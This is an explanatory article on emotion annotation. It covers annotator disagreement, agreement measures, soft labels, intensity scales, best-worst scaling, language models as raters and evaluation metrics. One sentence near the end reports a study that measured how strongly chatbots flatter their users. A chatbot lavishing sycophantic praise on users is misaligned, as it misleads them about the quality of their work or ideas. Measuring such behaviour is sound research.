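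Appraisals take a lot of work to collect, at 21 questions for each text, and strangers estimate them poorly. When the readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study estimated the writers' ratings, their errors were about as large overall as if they had given every post the average score. They did better on pleasantness and on whether the event supported the writer's goals. Pleasantness is close to valence, so a simple valence scale would have captured one of the appraisals that readers estimate best.

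Some of the questions are also ambiguous. Bagdon and colleagues ask, for example, how "sudden" it is to read a news article about a bombing. *Annotation and modeling of emotions in a textual corpus* (2025), which also labelled texts by how people evaluate situations, found that its annotators disagreed significantly, but with enough of a pattern for language models to learn. Appraisals seem most worthwhile when the people who wrote the texts can answer the questions, as in a study of how patients interpret what happens to them.

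### Do categories or dimensions come first?

Psychologists also disagree about which of these descriptions is more fundamental. Russell argues for valence and arousal. In his view, people are always in a state that is more or less pleasant and more or less activated, and they call it "fear" or "anger" when they interpret it in light of the situation. Cowen and Keltner argue for categories. In their video study, emotion words captured people's reports better than scales such as valence and arousal did, and in their speech study they found the same for what listeners hear in a voice.

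*Beyond Valence and Arousal* reports similar evidence from faces. Participants watched videos chosen to produce amusement, disgust, fear, sexual desire or no particular emotion, and their facial movements differed in ways that valence and arousal could not explain. This is evidence that two scales are not enough, but it is weaker evidence for categories, because a third or fourth scale might explain the differences.

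Cowen and Keltner's comparison has a similar weakness. They offered 34 words but only 14 scales, and a larger set of answers can carry more information whether the mind starts with categories or dimensions. The fact that words summarise people's answers well also doesn't show that their feelings were already sorted into categories, because participants had to put their feelings into words to answer.

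People building a dataset can choose between words and scales without settling this argument. They can convert emotion words into approximate positions on the scales by looking up how pleasant and activated people consider each word, but they can't tell from "unpleasant, highly activated" whether the emotion was fear or anger. This is a reason to collect words, provided there are enough examples of each. A call centre that only wants to know whether callers become less upset during a call can use a valence scale, which needs far fewer labelled calls than a list of 27 emotions.

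## Why do people disagree when they label the same text or recording?

Maya's three strangers chose from the same list, yet two answered "anger" and one answered "none". Such disagreement is common in emotion datasets. One stranger may have misread the message, or people may reasonably read it in two ways. Researchers treat the conflicting answers differently depending on which explanation they believe.

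### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people read 100 texts and mark whether each one conveys anger.

| | Second marks anger | Second does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First marks anger** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **First does not** | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 texts, but they would often agree even if they marked texts at random, because both rarely choose anger. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If their choices were unrelated, both would mark anger in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of texts, and neither would in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. Chance agreement is therefore 71%. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

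κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. *TamilEmo* (2022), which presents a dataset of Tamil comments, gives the formula as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example above, Dₒ is 0.15. Two answers drawn at random from all 200, of which 35 are "anger", differ 29% of the time, so Dₑ is 0.29 and alpha is also about 0.48. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha can handle more than two annotators and missing answers.

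Both measures can be low when an emotion is rare, even if people agree on most texts. If the two people had agreed on anger in only 1 text and on its absence in 84, they would still agree on 85 texts, but chance agreement would be 84% and kappa would fall to 0.04. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) had this problem in *Emotion Ratings* when three people judged whether sentences were emotional. The agreement scores were low, although all three gave the same answer for 392 sentences, more than half the data.

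Kappa also assumes one answer per text. If one annotator chooses anger and disgust and another chooses only anger, they partly agree, but kappa can't record that. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, worked around this by calculating alpha separately for each emotion. Their three annotators had labelled 1,677 sentences of Ernest Hemingway's novella *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three of Plutchik's eight emotions each. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, values that many researchers would consider too low to use.

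### How often do annotators disagree?

EmotionLines is a dataset of 29,245 lines from the sitcom *Friends* and from Messenger chats, each labeled by five crowdworkers. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) reports that the five disagreed on 72.6% of the lines and that 14.3% had no majority label. Results for speech are similar. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that five listeners were unanimous on 1,792 of the 6,902 clips of acted Italian speech in the Emozionalmente collection. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that full agreement was even less common on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions.

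| Dataset | Material | Options | People per item | All gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionLines | Sitcom dialogue and chats | 7 | 5 | 27.4% |
| Emozionalmente | Acted speech | 7 | 5 | 26.0% |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 28 | 3–5 | 13.6% |

These figures make disagreement look worse than it is, because a single dissenter breaks unanimity. If five people each independently had an 80% chance of giving the usual answer, all five would give it only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In GoEmotions, raters disagreed completely on only about 6% of comments.

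Labels vary much less when the same language model labels a text repeatedly. Inoshita and Ueno had GPT-5.4-mini label the DailyDialog conversations five times, and its labels differed on 12.5% of utterances. That figure isn't fairly comparable with 72.6%, because DailyDialog is a different dataset in which about 83% of the original labels are "neutral", and neutral remarks are easy to agree on. Inoshita and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having four language models label the same 2,000 GoEmotions comments that people had labelled, 40 times each. The models' labels varied only slightly more on comments that divided people (correlations of 0.20 to 0.24), so a developer can't find the ambiguous comments just by running a model repeatedly.

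### Labelling conversations again

Knowing what came before a remark should help annotators label it. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) took 200 utterances from each of four datasets that researchers use to test software on conversations. Four people relabelled each utterance, choosing one emotion from the dataset's list. The team treated the original label as a fifth annotator's, calculated kappa for every pair of annotators and averaged the results.

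| Dataset | Material | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | *Friends* | 0.43 |
| DailyDialog | Written everyday conversations | 0.29 |
| IEMOCAP | Scripted and improvised dialogues by actors | 0.27 |
| EmoryNLP | *Friends* | 0.14 |

MELD and EmoryNLP use dialogue from the same sitcom, yet agreement was three times as high on MELD. MELD's annotators had more than the transcript, and EmoryNLP's list of emotions includes "peaceful" and "powerful", which are hard to recognise in a line of dialogue. Either difference could explain the gap.

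At least four of the five labels matched in only 35% of cases, and most of those were neutral. The team made sure that every emotion appeared in the samples. If this made rare emotions more common than they are in the full datasets, agreement in the full datasets would be somewhat higher.

The team examined 100 utterances from each dataset to find out why people disagreed. Where only two or three labels matched, the speaker's intention was often unclear, or the speaker seemed to be doing two things at once, such as agreeing and mocking. These utterances also often lacked emotion words. A simple model that used such cues predicted whether agreement would be low, medium or high with 84% accuracy on MELD and 58% on EmoryNLP, although each test used only about 25 utterances. The pattern was reversed for utterances on which all five labels differed, so unclear intentions can't explain the most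 extreme disagreements.

### Three patterns of disagreement

Two datasets with the same alpha can have quite different problems. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) went back to the individual answers for the Hemingway novella and found three patterns. They then looked for the same patterns in GoEmotions and in BRIGHTER, a dataset of texts with strength ratings.

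**Overlapping categories.** Two of the Hemingway annotators named the same emotion first for 42% of sentences, but shared at least one emotion for 62%. When the first annotator chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. When the first chose fear, the other chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual, but each of them put fear and anticipation on the same sentence less often than chance would predict. They seem to have thought that anger and disgust could both apply to a sentence, but treated fear and anticipation as alternatives. In BRIGHTER, some emotions also went together, such as happiness and social warmth, while others rarely did, such as anger and happiness.

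Annotators can disagree because they draw the boundaries between emotions differently. One of the two Hemingway annotators never combined anger with joy, while the other did so more often than chance would predict. With only two people, it is hard to say whether they understood the emotions differently or one simply tended to add more labels. GoEmotions has enough raters to separate these explanations. Öhman and colleagues compared 76 raters with others who had labelled the same comments. Most chose about as many labels as the others did, but one chose almost two more per comment. After accounting for how many labels each rater tended to use, raters still differed on particular pairs. For instance, a rater might often use anger and annoyance together but keep sadness and grief apart.

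Much of the apparent disagreement over the Hemingway sentences came from one annotator not answering. The third annotator named an emotion for only 184 of the 1,677 sentences and left most of the rest blank, although the form had a "no emotion" option. If blanks count as "no emotion", this annotator's agreement with each of the others is about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 184 sentences alone, it is 0.38 to 0.39. The increase is partly due to the choice of sentences, because the other two annotators also agreed with each other more on those 184 (0.49, against 0.38 overall).

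BRIGHTER's annotators rated each emotion from 0 to 3, so Öhman and colleagues could separate disagreement over whether an emotion was present from disagreement over how strong it was. Disagreement over presence, measured from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when people split evenly, ranged from 0.22 for anger to 0.46 for fear and anxiety. Among people who thought the emotion was present, disagreement about its strength varied little between emotions. These results suggest that fear is harder to detect than anger, but not much harder to rate once detected. The two measures have different scales, so we can't tell from them which kind of disagreement is larger overall.

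### Does "fear" mean the same in every dataset?

The boundaries between emotions may differ between whole datasets as well as between annotators. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained a language model with a separate output for each of three datasets, GoEmotions, BRIGHTER and XED (film subtitles). They then used all three outputs to classify the same 2,765 texts. The output trained on BRIGHTER classified 71% of the texts as fearful, compared with 8% for the one trained on GoEmotions.

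Yet the order of the texts from least to most fearful was nearly the same in the two outputs (a correlation of 0.90). Öhman and Koufakou attribute much of the difference to how common fear was in the training labels, since a model trained on many fearful texts tends to predict fear more often. The longer list of emotions in GoEmotions was not the main cause, because adding its "nervousness" category to "fear" made little difference. A researcher looking for the hundred most fearful posts would probably get similar ones with either dataset, but the percentage of posts labeled fearful would differ greatly.

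The problem with surprise is more serious. The two outputs gave high surprise scores to different texts, so changing the cutoff can't fix it. "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" was near the 77th percentile for surprise on the subtitle-trained output, but only the 5th on BRIGHTER's. When the team compared tweets from 2016 and 2017, surprise was higher in 2016 on one output and higher in 2017 on the other. The differences were small, and human labels showed almost none.

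The datasets differ in their texts as well as their annotators, so the experiment doesn't prove that the annotators understood "surprise" differently. But a shared label isn't enough to show that two systems measure the same thing.

### Majority votes and soft labels

Most classifiers need one answer per text, so researchers usually keep the majority answer, as they did with Maya's message. This discards the dissenting votes and any sign of how close the result was. A strict majority rule also discards texts and recordings for which no answer got more than half the votes. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) compared three rules for combining labels and found that a strict majority left the least data for testing. Researchers who keep recordings without a majority need a way to break ties. Giordano and colleagues chose whichever tied emotion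 came first in their list, which decided the label for about a tenth of their test clips.

A soft label instead records the share of annotators who chose each emotion. *VoxEmo* (2026), a test of speech software, gives an example in which one of five annotators hears a neutral voice, two hear anger, two hear sadness and nobody hears happiness. The soft label is [0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0], which preserves the tie between anger and sadness. When annotators can choose several emotions, the shares can add up to more than 1.

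Soft labels lose information too, because they don't record who chose what. Öhman and colleagues show this with three invented sets of answers.

| First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion | One person saw both emotions |
| Fear | Fear | Anticipation | People gave rival readings |
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | Left blank | One person did not answer |

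In the first two cases, the soft label is two-thirds fear and one-third anticipation. The third case gives the same result if the researcher counts the blank as "no emotion", but if the researcher leaves it out, fear rises to 1 and anticipation to one-half. A majority vote gives "fear" in all three cases.

A soft label also needs enough annotators to be accurate. With three, the share who choose a given emotion can only be 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1, which is a very rough estimate of how readers in general would divide.

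### Error to remove or information to keep?

The traditional view is that disagreement is mostly error, because annotators get tired, misread instructions and miss jokes. The remedy is then to write clearer guidelines, discuss difficult cases and take a vote. *NepEMO* (2025), which presents a dataset of Nepali Reddit posts, reports "almost perfect" agreement among three annotators who worked through several rounds and resolved their conflicts. This shows that people can learn to apply the same rules, but not how three new readers would label the posts, since the annotators' final answers were no longer independent.

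The evidence that voting removes some error is stronger. In the Italian study, individual listeners chose the actor's intended emotion 66.4% of the time, while the most common of the five answers matched it for 79.1% of clips. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports a similar gain for text. Annotators read descriptions of events with the emotion word removed and guessed which emotion the writer had named. Single answers were wrong 27.8% of the time for male writers and 23.6% for female writers, compared with 23.4% and 18.2% for majority answers.

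Those dissenting votes counted as errors because the researchers had an independent answer to compare them with. If the question is how a voice sounds to listeners, someone who hears sadness in a recording meant to convey fear has not made a mistake. Voting also can't correct errors that most people share. The Italian listeners often confused fear with sadness and joy with surprise, and voting did not remove these confusions. Poor sound explained little of the disagreement, since removing votes that listeners had flagged for audio quality raised alpha only from 0.476 to 0.501.

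The other view is that disagreement is information about the text and its readers. Öhman and colleagues cite the computational linguist Barbara Plank, who argued in 2022 that researchers should not assume such variation is error. The recurring pairs of emotions and the raters' consistent habits support this view, because careless clicking would not produce them. But a consistent mistake can also produce a pattern. For example, a rater who thinks "grief" means any sadness will misuse the label in the same way each time. Öhman and colleagues acknowledge that they can describe the patterns but can't establish what caused them. Having the same people label the same texts again some weeks later would help, since someone who contradicts their earlier answer probably wasn't expressing a settled reading.

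Keeping the disagreement in training data can improve software, but not on every measure. On four English speech datasets, Chou found that systems trained on all the ratings outperformed those trained on majority labels. Giordano and colleagues found little change in the emotion their models ranked first, but the probabilities came closer to the listeners' votes. Similarly, in the Hemingway study, training on soft labels lowered F1 from 0.616 to 0.589 but brought the model's probabilities closer to the annotators' vote shares. This doesn't contradict Chou's result, because the study's yes-or-no labels already kept minority views by counting an emotion as present if even one annotator had chosen it.

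In a small experiment, *Fear Is Not Always Fear* used a language model to correct suspicious training labels. The corrections brought no consistent improvement, but they changed the labels of only 62 of about 68,000 training texts, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether a thorough clean-up would help.

Treating every answer as valid can hide a model's mistakes. Ben Khalifa and colleagues also scored eight language models by counting a prediction as correct if it matched any of the five human labels. The models scored between 70% and 97%. Under this rule, one careless annotator can turn a model's mistake into a correct answer, and the test gets easier as annotators disagree more.

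Each view fits some of the evidence. The blank answers in the Hemingway data are a fault in the records, while the split between fear and anticipation looks like two sensible readings of the same sentence. Agreement scores and vote shares don't show which of these caused a disagreement, so Öhman and colleagues recommend keeping every annotator's original answers, with blanks recorded separately from "no emotion". Anyone can then take a majority vote or calculate a soft label. Many datasets don't allow this. *VoxEmo* could calculate soft labels for only five of the datasets it used, because the others had not published individual votes.

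## How is the strength of an emotion measured on a scale with fixed ends?

Annotators who agree that a message is angry can still disagree about how angry it is. Many users need to know the strength too, such as a complaints team with fifty angry emails that wants to open the angriest first. Researchers record strength, or intensity, on bounded scales, which have a fixed lowest and highest value. Converting a score from one scale to another, such as from 2 out of 3 to 67 out of 100, can change what it means.

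### The scales in use

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) presents nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages. Fluent speakers marked the emotions they perceived in each text and rated the strength of each emotion as 0 (no emotion), 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high). The dataset includes strength ratings for ten of the languages. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a research competition that used the same ratings and added Amharic.

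Other scales have far more points. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, asked 190 people to rate emotions in computer-written texts from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1, which allows 71 answers. Fabozzi, Kim and Goetzmann (2026), in *Beyond Sentiment Classification*, had two annotators score 1,177 short phrases from 0 to 100 on each of eight emotions. Scales this fine usually appear on screen as sliders.

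The Self-Assessment Manikin, which the psychologist Peter Lang introduced in 1980, measures emotion with three rows of cartoon figures. The valence row runs from frowning to smiling, the arousal row from sleepy to wide-eyed and agitated, and the dominance row from tiny to huge. In the nine-point version, people mark one of the five figures in each row or a gap between two of them. Because the scale uses pictures, it can be used by people who read poorly or speak different languages.

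| Scale | Typical use | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | One emotion in a text | No emotion | High intensity |
| 0 to 7 in steps of 0.1 | One emotion in a text | No emotion | Highest possible intensity |
| 1 to 9 with pictures | Valence | Frowning figure | Smiling figure |
| 0 to 100 | One emotion in a text | Complete absence | Strongest possible expression |
| 0 to 100 | Valence | Very negative | Very positive |
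| 0 to 1 | A classifier's output | The model rules the emotion out | The model is certain of it |

On a scale from 0 to 100, a score of 0 for anger means no anger, but a score of 0 for valence means the most negative feeling, and 50 is neutral. A researcher who merges two datasets without checking this could mistake misery for a neutral state.

### What the end points mean

"The strongest possible expression" of anger depends on what the rater can imagine. One rater might give "I'm furious about this refund" 90 because they are thinking of customer emails, while another gives it 50 because they are thinking of death threats, though both may perceive the same amount of anger. A rater who gives an early text 100 also can't give a higher score to an angrier one that comes later.

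Researchers can help annotators use the numbers in the same way by describing the points on the scale or giving examples. Fabozzi and colleagues trained their two annotators over video calls with written scoring rules. A score of 70 then depends on those rules, and another team may give 70 to a milder or stronger phrase.

The steps between the ends may not be equal either, although averaging the ratings treats them as if they were. On BRIGHTER's scale, for example, the step from 0 to 1 separates a text without fear from one with some fear, while the step from 2 to 3 separates moderate fear from strong fear.

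BRIGHTER's rules for combining ratings add another distortion. An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators gave it 1 or more and the average is above 0.5. The team then rounds the average up to the next whole number. If four annotators rate a text's sadness as 1 and a fifth rates it as 2, the average is 1.2 and the final label is 2. The dataset therefore records moderate sadness although four out of five people called it low. The strength ratings also affect whether an emotion counts as present. Ratings of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.4, so the emotion counts as absent, but if one of the two people who answered 1 had answered 2, it would count as present.

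Suppose a developer multiplies these labels by 33.3 to train software that reports emotions from 0 to 100. The labels become 0, 33, 67 and 100. The annotators had only four answers to choose from, so their labels can't distinguish 67 from 68, although the new scale appears to. The new scale also makes strong sadness appear exactly three times as strong as low sadness. The top value is the most misleading, because a user will probably take 100 to mean the most sadness a text could express, when it only means "high intensity". Annotators might have given a 3 both to a text about a cancelled holiday and to one about a child's death.

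A 1-to-9 scale is also easy to convert incorrectly because its lowest value is not zero. The correct formula for converting it to a 0-to-100 scale is (rating − 1) / 8 × 100, which puts the neutral rating of 5 at 50. Dividing the rating by 9 and multiplying by 100 puts it at 56, so every neutral text is scored as slightly pleasant.

### Raters' habits

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, list four common faults of rating scales. Different people give the same item different numbers, and one person gives it different numbers on different days. People also favour part of the scale, often the middle. Step size is a problem too, because people want to answer between the points of a coarse scale, while a fine scale can overwhelm them and make their answers less consistent.

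A single person's score of 63 out of 100 is less exact than it looks, because the same person may give a different score the next time. In one study, people rated words and short phrases from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They saw 180 of the items twice, from a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases, the same person gave a different rating the second time. These ratings differed by 1.27 points on average, equivalent to 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

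Averaging many raters' scores cancels out much of this inconsistency, and researchers can also adjust for how each rater tends to use the scale. A common method subtracts each rater's own average and divides by the spread of their ratings, so that a cautious rater's 60 can count as much as a bold rater's 90. But this assumes that the raters saw similar texts. If one rater received the angriest emails, the adjustment would wrongly lower that rater's scores, as if habit had raised them.

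### Crowding at zero and at the top

Most texts express few of the emotions on a list, so many ratings are zero. In Fabozzi and colleagues' test set of 295 phrases, 206 had a rating of 0 for fear and 191 had a rating of 0 for optimism. A program that always answered 0 for fear would be right for about 70% of these phrases but would never detect fear.

Scores can also pile up at the other end for purely mathematical reasons. VADER, a widely used program for rating valence, has a dictionary in which each word has a score between −4 and 4. It adjusts these for context, so "hardly annoyed" counts for less than "very annoyed!", and adds them up. To fit the sum S between −1 and 1, it calculates a "compound" score:

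compound = S / √(S² + 15)

| Sum of word scores | Compound score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.459 |
| 5 | 0.791 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 0.997 |
| 200 | 1.000 |

The formula works well for a tweet, where one extra positive word changes the score noticeably. In a long text, the sum keeps growing but the score barely changes because it is already close to its limit. Rounded to two decimals, the score is 1 for any sum above about 39. A text can reach that sum with roughly twenty more positive words than negative ones, since each "good" adds 1.9.

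In *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, Munin, Ong and colleagues (2025) scored transcripts of strangers getting to know each other by video. The transcripts had about 2,800 words each, and 99.2% of them had a compound score of 1, the top of the scale. In another set, with about 480 words each, only 4.7% did. The team dropped the compound score for the long transcripts because a measure that gives almost everyone the same number can't show who was happier. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results would avoid most of the problem.

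### A probability is not a strength

A classifier's output also runs from 0 to 1 but, like Hume AI's scores, it is a probability, not a measure of strength. A good classifier should give "I'm slightly annoyed" a score near 1 for annoyance, because the sentence almost certainly expresses it, while a person rating the strength of the annoyance would choose a low number.

Diallo and colleagues altered the internal activity of a language model to make its writing more emotional, in eight steps from no alteration to a strong one. People then rated the texts from 0 to 7, and a classifier gave each emotion a probability. For disgust, the average human rating rose from 0.75 to 4.86, which is 69% of the scale. The classifier's score rose to between 0.9 and 1.0. Multiplying that score by 7 to match the human scale would give 6.3 to 7, nearly the strongest disgust possible.

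For anger, the difference went the other way. Human ratings rose from 0.91 to 3.10, but the classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score for the same texts rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. The classifier has to divide a total probability of 1 among its categories, so a higher score for disgust leaves less for the others. The human raters had a separate scale for each emotion and could give a text high scores for both.

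Probabilities can still be useful for sorting. Classifiers often assign higher probabilities to stronger expressions, so the emails with the highest probability of anger may well include the angriest ones. But a developer should check the probabilities against people's ratings of strength before sorting by them.

### Best-worst scaling

Many of these problems arise because people have to turn an impression into a number. It is easier to compare two texts and decide which is angrier. Researchers could ask about every possible pair, but for the 3,207 words and phrases that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used, that would mean more than five million questions. Best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere developed around 1990, obtains similar information from far fewer:

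1. Put the texts into sets of four, so that each text appears in several sets with different companions. With twice as many sets as texts, each text appears in eight.
2. Show people each set and ask which text expresses the *most* anger and which the *least*.
3. For each text, count how often people chose it as most and as least angry.
4. Subtract the second count from the first and divide by the number of times people saw the text.

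Suppose one person judges every set, and an email appears in eight of them. The person picks it as the angriest five times, the least angry once, and neither twice. Its score is (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. These scores run from −1 to 1, and researchers often convert them to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and dividing by 2, which gives this email 0.75.

The method is efficient because the two answers give the order of five of the six pairs in a set. If A is the angriest of four emails and D the least angry, then A is angrier than B, C and D, and both B and C are angrier than D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown, and other sets may reveal it.

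Raters' habits matter much less with this method. Nobody can favour the middle of the scale, because there isn't one. A person who thinks all four emails are mild gives the same answers as someone who thinks they are all extreme, as long as both put the emails in the same order.

### Is it more reliable than rating?

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the two methods on the same words and phrases. They collected about 64,000 ratings from −4 to 4 and about 64,000 choices of the most positive and most negative item in a set of four. To measure reliability, they randomly split each method's answers into two halves, calculated scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 100 times. A correlation of 1 means the two halves produced the same ranking.

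| Items | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| All words and phrases | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation, such as "no" or "never" | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The overall difference is small because both methods are very reliable with this many answers. But it is large for the 83 positive phrases with a negation, where two groups of raters produced almost unrelated rankings. People may find it hard to decide how positive "nothing wrong" is on its own, but easy to place it between "terrible" and "wonderful". Whole sentences are often at least as complicated as these phrases, so this is probably the best reason to use comparisons for text.

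Best-worst scaling also matched the rating scale's reliability of 0.95 with only 30% as many answers, but each answer requires someone to read four items and make two choices. At that point people had read each item about 12 times, compared with 10 times for the rating scale, so the method saves much less money than the number of answers suggests. The study left the question of mental effort open. A team that pays annotators by the hour would need to time both methods on its own texts to know whether it would save money.

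Reliable ratings can also be inaccurate, since both groups may make the same mistake, such as missing sarcasm. The experiment tested ratings of how positive or negative an item is, which may be easier to judge than how much fear it expresses.

### Language models as judges

Researchers have since asked whether language models also judge better by comparing texts. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 estimate the strength of joy, anger, fear or sadness in tweets that people had already scored by best-worst scaling. The table shows the correlation between the model's scores and the human ones, where 1 is perfect.

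| What the model did | Average correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Rated one tweet from 0 to 1 | 0.14–0.15 |
| Rated one tweet from 0 to 10, with at most the ends described | 0.52–0.53 |
| Rated one tweet from 0 to 10, with every point described | 0.62 |
| Rated four tweets at once, on various scales | 0.63–0.66 |
| Chose between two tweets | 0.77 |
| Chose the most and least intense of four | 0.78 |

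GPT-3.5's ratings were nearly useless when it scored a single tweet from 0 to 1, but much better when it saw four tweets at a time and used the same scale. Being able to compare tweets seems to have helped, even though the model still had to give a number.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods, because the model judged the same sets of four as the human annotators. A tweet that happened to be grouped with unusually angry ones would get a low score from both, which would raise the correlation. This overlap can't explain the whole advantage, since choosing between pairs worked almost as well. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

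Newer work makes direct rating look better. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports that language models' ratings cluster on certain numbers, which differ between models. The remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model gives a probability of 0.1 to "1", 0.6 to "2" and 0.3 to "3", it will usually print "2", but the weighted average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.2. With this correction, direct rating did at least as well as comparing pairs. The correction requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

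Best-worst scaling can also help a model choose which emotion a sentence expresses. In *CHEER-Ekman*, Duong, Luong and colleagues (2025) used 1,350 sentences that convey an emotion through the body, such as "my eyes almost fell out of my head". They had a small language model choose the sentences in each set that most and least represented joy, then repeated this for Ekman's other five emotions. Each sentence was given the emotion for which it scored highest. This raised F1 from 31.6, when the model was asked directly, to 50.6, slightly above a model trained on the task (49.6). The best result took 36 times as many sets as sentences, and increasing this to 72 times brought no further gain. That is a lot of computing to match a small trained model, so the method makes most sense where there are no labels to train on.

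Other researchers have used best-worst scaling for qualities unrelated to emotion categories. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) had two people use it to judge how strongly chatbots praise their users. The two agreed with a kappa of 0.75, counting near misses as partial agreement, compared with 0.62 between a language model and the human labels.

### The scores depend on the set

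Annotators must choose an angriest text from every set of four, even if all four are polite thank-you notes. Each answer adds one point to one text and takes one from another, so the scores in any collection, whether of furious emails or calm ones, average exactly 0, or 0.5 after conversion to a scale from 0 to 1.

A company that scored its January emails in one batch and its June emails in another would get the same average for both, whatever its customers felt. To compare the two months, it would have to mix the emails before making the sets, or include some of the same emails in both batches as reference points. Similarly, a converted score of 0 means only that people chose the text as the least angry every time they saw it, so the text may still contain some anger.

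The method also can't score one new message on its own. To solve this, Bagdon and colleagues (2024) used the scores from GPT-3.5's comparisons to train a smaller model that could score single tweets. It did nearly as well as one trained on the human scores. Its scores still depend on the original collection, so a model trained on angry tweets may score an irritated business email close to zero.

A rating scale with clear descriptions is better than best-worst scaling for finding out whether an emotion is present or whether its average level has changed. Best-worst scaling suits questions about order, such as which complaints to answer first.

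### Correlation and concordance

Researchers usually test intensity predictions with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if the predictions lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against the true values, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It ignores where the line is and how steep it is, so predictions can correlate perfectly with the true values even if every prediction is wrong.

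| Text | True intensity | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The prediction rises by 0.1 for every increase of 0.2 in the true value, so the correlation is perfect (r = 1), but three of the four predictions are wrong. The model's predictions are too high for weak emotions and too low for strong ones.

The concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, penalises such errors. Its formula is

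CCC = 2rσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

where μₓ and μᵧ are the averages of the predictions and the true values, and σₓ and σᵧ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely they spread. The predictions above have an average of 0.55 and a variance (σₓ²) of 0.0125, while the true values have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. With r = 1, the top of the formula is 2 × √(0.0125 × 0.05) = 0.05. The bottom is 0.0125 + 0.05 + 0.05² = 0.065. The CCC is 0.05 / 0.065 ≈ 0.77.

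Most of the loss comes from the narrow range of the predictions. If the model's average had been correct but its range just as narrow, the CCC would have been only slightly higher, at 0.80. Models often make this error because predicting close to the average helps them avoid large mistakes.

A team that only wants to sort emails can rely on a correlation, but a team that wants to alert a supervisor whenever anger passes 0.75 needs a good CCC. In the example, no prediction reaches 0.75, so the supervisor would not be alerted to text D.

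Both measures can be misleading when many texts score zero. Suppose that 70% of texts have no anger, and that 10% each have a strength of 1, 2 and 3. A program detects anger perfectly but can't judge its strength, so it answers 2 for every angry text and 0 for the rest. Its correlation with the true values would be 0.90 and its CCC 0.89. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017), which describes an early competition, also reports the correlation for only those tweets with a true intensity of at least 0.5. A program that detects emotion without measuring its strength would do badly on that test.

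### How well do language models predict intensity?

In SemEval-2025 Task 11, teams predicted the strength of each emotion from 0 to 3. The table compares the best team's correlation in five languages with that of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the organisers trained on the same data. The last column gives the best result that Muhammad and colleagues got in the BRIGHTER study by prompting a large language model without training it on the task.

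| Language | Best team | Trained RoBERTa | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.623 |
| English | 0.840 | 0.641 | 0.560 |
| Spanish | 0.808 | 0.726 | 0.607 |
| Chinese | 0.722 | 0.405 | 0.519 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.650 | 0.016 | 0.364 |

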